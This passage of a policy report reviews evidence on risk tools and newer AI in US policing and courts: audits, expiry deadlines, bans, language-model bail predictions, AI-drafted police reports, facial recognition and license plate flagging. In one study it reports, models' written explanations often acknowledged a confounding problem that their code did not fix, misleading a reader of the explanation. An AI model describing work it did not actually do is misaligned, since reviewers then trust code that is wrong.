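Average results over many cases would be more informative than individual failures, but they take years to collect. Judges in the mid-Atlantic study had about 610 cases each over three and a half years. If a judge released 83% of those defendants and 16% of those released committed misconduct, the margin of error on the misconduct rate would be about 3 percentage points, which is larger than the average gap of 2.4 points between the judges and the tool. Feedback to the whole court would be more reliable, but it wouldn't show individual judges how they were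 doing.

Audits by inspectors general are a good way to find out what staff actually do. Audits in Chicago and Los Angeles showed that police used their lists of people in ways that differed greatly from the programs' stated purposes or rules. Inspectors general can also check paperwork. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that a Treasury inspector general found inconsistencies in how the IRS tracks its procedures for evaluating data quality in high-impact models.

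An audit takes skilled staff and a legal right to see the data, which Eticas lacked when it examined VioGén. It also can't measure a tool's effect unless the agency has kept the right records, as the Los Angeles inspector general found. And it may come too late, as happened in Chicago, where the inspector general published its audit of a city program after the program had ended.

Chicago had a different problem, because commanders received names with little guidance about what to do. Instructions for acting on a prediction would have addressed that. VioGén's rules do specify a response to each risk level, but these responses take staff time and may make officers less willing to raise a level. Clear instructions can also spread a bad policy, such as the repeated home visits in Pasco County. An agency therefore needs to test the response as well as the prediction.

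An expiry date would end a tool's use unless the agency renewed it with new evidence. Chicago's list had no expiry date and ran for more than six years. The closest federal equivalent was the April 3, 2026 deadline for agencies to stop using any high-impact tool that lacked the required safeguards. Before the deadline, FedScoop reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using an app called Mobile Fortify without a finished impact assessment. None of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed assessment either, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*.

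The deadline had mixed results at DHS, which did not publish its updated safeguards until July. ICE reclassified a license plate tool as a pilot, although it had been in use since September 2025, and deleted the entries about its safeguards. ICE also retired its Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated people in immigration proceedings from one to five on their risk of absconding. Nobody outside the agency knows whether the deadline led to the score's retirement. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded in October that DHS and ICE still fell short of even minimal transparency standards. An expiry date needs an enforcer outside the agency. It also means paying for repeated evaluations and sometimes losing a useful tool because the evidence is late.

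Banning a tool removes the need to prove that human review of it works. Green supports bans on tools that would be unjust even if they were accurate, and reports that several US jurisdictions have banned or suspended police use of facial recognition and predictive policing. But a ban gives up any benefits of the tool, such as the additional releases without cash bail in Utah. It also may not end the practice the tool supported, since police can select people without a score, as they did in Pasco County's later program. A narrower option is to ban only particular uses of a prediction. READI Chicago did something like this voluntarily by not giving its list to law enforcement.

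## Whether the findings hold for newer AI in policing and courts

The older results probably apply to newer AI only in part. Police and courts still have the same incentives and workloads, but the newer tools work very differently. Apparently nobody has run a randomized trial in which judges decided real criminal cases with a language model's advice. The closest evidence comes from tests on past cases, a study of law students reviewing debt claims, and trials in police departments. Meanwhile, police have already stopped and jailed people because of AI flags.

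### What has changed in the tools

Most of the older tools calculated a score from a few facts about a person, which judges often already knew. Researchers could later compare the score with what the person did.

A large language model can read the whole case file and give reasons for its advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that machine learning outperforms older methods most when the data are rich, as with text, audio and video. Systems that read more may therefore be able to exceed the older tools' accuracy.

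Newer systems can also be harder to check. Whether a defendant misses a court date is a fairly clear test of a prediction, but legal opinions have no similar test of correctness. If a model summarizes a police report and omits a detail that helps the defendant, no later event reveals the mistake.

### Language models as predictors

Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs for the Dane County cases to Llama 3, a model Meta released in April 2024, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Llama 3 would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. The researchers found no clear difference in how often the model and the judge released people who then got into trouble. In the 2024 version of their paper, the model's overall error rate was also higher than the judge's.

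This is weak evidence of what a language model could do at its best. The prompt included an instruction to weigh needless incarceration against the risks of release, but not how common misconduct was or how much each kind of error mattered. Without this information, the model was too strict. Its extra errors may reflect that strictness more than an inability to rank people by risk. The same problem affected the comparison between the judge and the PSA.

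Llama 3 is several generations behind the best models, and apparently nobody has published the same test with a current one. A current model might choose a more sensible level of strictness. But it couldn't recover facts missing from the PSA's inputs, so giving it the full case file would probably help more.

Other tests with models from 2024 were also discouraging. In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo whether 1,000 Florida defendants would reoffend. All three predicted reoffending too often, and none was more accurate than COMPAS or a majority vote of laypeople. Their average accuracy was within two percentage points of COMPAS's, though, without any training for the task.

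The models' answers also changed for reasons that shouldn't matter. Attaching a photo altered the predictions, apparently regardless of what it showed. An instruction not to discriminate could make a model predict reoffending for far fewer people. A points system gives the same score however a clerk words the request, but an agency using a language model would have to test its exact prompt and retest it after every change.

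Agencies might also ask a language model to build a risk tool. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) gave 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models this kind of task, using settings where past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. For example, a child might look low-risk in the data because an earlier intervention worked. A tool that ignored this could recommend withholding help from similar children. The table shows how often the models' code accounted for the effect of past decisions when the prompt gave no hint about it.

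| Setting | Models tested in August 2026 | Newer models available in September |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| Health care | 0% | 2% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% |

When the prompt described how decisions affect outcomes, nearly all of the newer models' responses handled the problem correctly. Without that description, 57% of their child welfare responses acknowledged the problem in the explanation but didn't fix it in the code. A reviewer who read only the explanation could easily think the code fixed it.

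### Language models in legal review

The most encouraging study involves debt cases in which the defendant never responded. Before the Superior Court of Los Angeles County rules for the creditor, its staff must check the paperwork against a list of legal requirements, spending about four minutes on each case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that recommends an answer for each requirement and links it to the relevant passage in the file.

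In a randomized study with 66 law students, those given the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate at judging requirements and took 26% less time than those without it. They caught most of its mistakes but sometimes accepted a wrong answer in cases that unaided students got right.

The evidence that the assistant helps people catch the worst cases is weaker. The published rates imply that students with the assistant rejected 9 of 11 cases with a fatal defect, compared with 8 of 11 for students without it. Those with the assistant did much better at spotting claims for too much money, finding 17 of 18 compared with 11. The students had up to ten minutes per case, so court staff might use the assistant differently.

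Still, the result suggests when human review can work. A student can open the cited page and see whether the date of the last payment is there, but a judge can't do the same with a prediction that someone will miss court. Worledge and colleagues suggest using AI for tasks in which people can verify an answer faster than they can find it.

Legal reasoning is harder to verify, and models have been worse at it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 was more than 97% accurate at extracting details such as dates and parties, but the models averaged below 40% on substantive analysis. Judges who read the answers warned that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully." Newer models would probably do better, but errors that are only visible on careful reading are especially dangerous in a court where hearings last less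 than five minutes.

Language models could make decisions more consistent. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found much less disagreement among models than among people. But models that agree may also share mistakes, so a second model could be a weaker check than a second judge.

Lawyers may also be able to persuade a language model to change its answer, which they can't do with a points system. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) studies this in 20 model set-ups, drawing on earlier findings that a model's size and reasoning ability affect how persuadable it is. If persuasion has a large effect, defendants with skilled lawyers could benefit at the expense of those without them.

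### AI-drafted police reports

Draft One, a product of the police technology company Axon, drafts police reports from body camera audio, and the officer then corrects and signs them. Axon's publicity quoted an officer who said that colleagues using Draft One spent 82% less time on reports.

In *No Man's Hand* (2024), Adams, Barter and colleagues tested whether an AI report-writing product, which then used GPT-4, saved police officers time in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 officers to use it and 43 to write as usual, then timed 755 reports. They found no significant time saving.

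Their main estimate, a saving of 30 minutes per report, is too imprecise to be useful because the 95% interval runs from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. A more informative analysis, which gives less weight to extreme times, found that reports took about 2% less time, with an interval from 20% less to 20% more. The trial therefore makes a saving anywhere near 82% very unlikely, but is consistent with a saving of 10%. One likely reason for the result is that officers also have to enter details about every person and piece of property themselves.

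Later evidence is also mostly unfavorable. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, and the digital rights group EFF reports that the time officers spent checking drafts reduced the time it saved. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, cites a 2025 study in which a different tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. However, KQED reports that police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took an average of 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 minutes without it. If officers there chose when to use the tool, they may have used it for simpler incidents.

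Asking officers whether a tool saves time is a poor substitute for timing them. Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Writing at the speed of hype*, found that 48% of the Manchester officers assigned to use the tool said it saved time. In Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, one of the trial's researchers suggests that officers feel they are saving time because writing with the tool takes less thought.

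In a 2026 study by Adams and others, 92 supervisors who approve reports rated 80 reports from a randomized trial without knowing which ones officers had written with AI. They couldn't tell the two kinds apart. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate (p = 0.038), but approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22%. The accuracy finding is tentative because the researchers tested six qualities, and a simple correction for this would raise the p-value to about 0.23. If the finding is right, the supervisors noticed a problem but it didn't change their decisions.

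Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that these reports influence pretrial detention and plea bargains. Judges in Utah read the officer's account before setting bail. If a language model drafts that account, it can affect bail even in a court that doesn't use a risk score.

It is also hard to find out how carefully officers check the drafts. EFF reports that Draft One's original draft disappears when the officer closes the window. Departments therefore can't count how often officers correct it the way a court can count overrides of a risk score.

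### AI that reviews the police

AI has had clearer effects when agencies used it to check officers' conduct. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports two randomized trials in which AI reviewed body camera footage at large US agencies. In a department under a consent decree (a court-supervised reform agreement), officers behaved unprofessionally less often. In an agency without outside oversight, officers had more interactions that were highly professional.

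AI may also help identify illegal stops. In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi trained language models on 41,332 stops that lawyers had already assessed. They report that their best model was more than 90% accurate overall, and 95% accurate on the 85% of stops where it was most confident. These figures imply that it was right on only a little over 60% of the remaining stops, and a department could send those to a lawyer. But the model reads the officer's description of the stop, so it can't detect when that description is false.

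### Flags that led to arrests and stops

Facial recognition software compares a photo of an unknown person with a database and returns possible matches. The opinion piece *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) cites at least three cases reported in the past year in which someone spent months in jail because of a wrong match. These cases show that human review can fail badly, but not how often it does. Police have kept the software's role from courts and defendants, so other cases may be unknown.

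Some officers may not be checking the matches at all. According to Bennie Thompson, a member of Congress, ICE officials described a match by the agency's Mobile Fortify app as "definitive" and said an officer could ignore evidence of citizenship, even a birth certificate. If his account is accurate, the agency allows officers to disregard the evidence most likely to reveal a mistake.

The US Border Patrol uses license plate readers to find drivers whose travel looks suspicious. The Associated Press' *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with suspicious travel patterns* (2025) reports that the agency wrote its own criteria, and that agents have stopped people for things like driving on backcountry roads or making short trips to the border region. According to former officials, the agency tried to keep the program out of court documents and proposed dropping charges to avoid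 revealing details about it. Several Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether the program is legal (Tau and Burke, 2025, *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program*).

Drivers may never learn why police stopped them. Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops* (2025) describes how a Texas sheriff's deputy pulled over Alek Schott, claiming he had drifted between lanes. Dashcam footage later disproved the claim. Officers held Schott for over an hour and searched his truck but found nothing.

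In September 2026, Techdirt described an investigation by the news site 404 Media into Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. One unit examined Kyle Olson's financial activity, and police in Montana then stopped him, citing an obstructed license plate. Olson learned about the unit from a document the government had to hand over in court. The document describes an agent reviewing databases, so it doesn't establish that an algorithm selected him.

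The practice seems to be spreading. Stanley (2025) of the ACLU warned that Flock, which sells license plate readers to local police, had apparently started analyzing drivers' movements for signs of suspicious behavior. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns* summarizes an October 2026 ACLU report that such stops are increasing.

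Even a very accurate system would flag mostly innocent drivers if few drivers are smuggling anything. In a made-up example, a million drivers pass the cameras, 100 of them are carrying drugs, and the system flags 90% of the smugglers and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 smugglers and about 10,000 innocent people. A system with one-tenth as many false alarms would still flag about 1,000 innocent people, or 92% of everyone it flagged. The real rates are unknown because the agency apparently hasn't published how many flagged drivers police stopped and searched without finding anything.

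The table summarizes how well researchers have tested each use.

| Use of newer AI | Main evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Predicting misconduct or reoffending | Tests on past cases, mostly with models from 2024 |
| Checking legal paperwork | A randomized study with law students |
| Drafting police reports | A randomized trial of time saved and a blind study of quality |
| Reviewing body camera footage | Two randomized trials |
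| Identifying suspects by face | Reports of individual wrongful arrests |
| Flagging drivers for stops | News investigations and court documents |

The uses that lead most directly to arrests and searches therefore have the weakest evidence here.

### Reasons to expect similar results

A judge who received a memo from a language model would still have a heavy caseload, the same limited choices, and the risk of criticism if a released defendant committed a crime. If the type of bail affects only a few defendants' behavior, as the Dane County evaluators estimated, even perfect advice could prevent little misconduct.

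The Manchester trial fits this argument because the tool sped up at most one part of a longer job. The study of supervisors also fits it. They approved AI-assisted reports at the usual rate, even though they rated them as less accurate.

### Reasons to expect different results

Older tools had small effects partly because officials often ignored them. People may find it harder to ignore newer AI that fluently explains why its advice fits the case in front of them. Zhang and Coston cite a randomized study by Herdağdelen and colleagues in which expert data analysts followed their AI agent's preferences in 86% of choices, even though the researchers had assigned those preferences at random. The agent strongly influenced the analysts' choices, though those choices weren't necessarily wrong, since more than one option may have been reasonable.

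If judges respond similarly, good advice will help more than a risk score did and bad advice will do more harm. The null results for older tools are therefore weak evidence that newer ones will be harmless.

Newer systems can also affect many more people. A court calculates a PSA only after an arrest, while a plate reader program can screen everyone who drives past a camera and cause a police stop that would not otherwise have happened. The deputy who makes the stop may have no way to check why the program flagged the car.

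A court could test these arguments by randomly giving judges the case file alone, the file with a risk score, or the file with a language model's memo. Researchers could also show judges closed cases with deliberately wrong advice, which would put no defendant at risk. The two sides would expect different results:

| Measure | If the older findings apply | If newer AI is different |
|---|---|---|
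| Decisions that change | A few percentage points, as with the PSA | Many more |
| Response to wrong advice | Judges often ignore it, as they ignore good advice | Judges follow it more often when it comes with a persuasive explanation |
| Pretrial misconduct at the same release rate | No detectable change | Lower if the advice is good, higher if it is bad |
| Effect over time | Fades as judges return to old habits | Lasts or grows as judges check less |

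The evidence so far doesn't clearly favor either column. The debt case study gives some reason to expect larger benefits when people can check the answer against a document. Predictions about a defendant's behavior can't be checked that way, so we shouldn't assume the same benefit for bail.

Any such trial would also have to deal with how quickly models change. Chicago's police replaced their list faster than researchers could study it, and AI companies now replace models within months. After the trial ends, a court could keep withholding the memo in a small random share of cases to detect whether a new model changes decisions.
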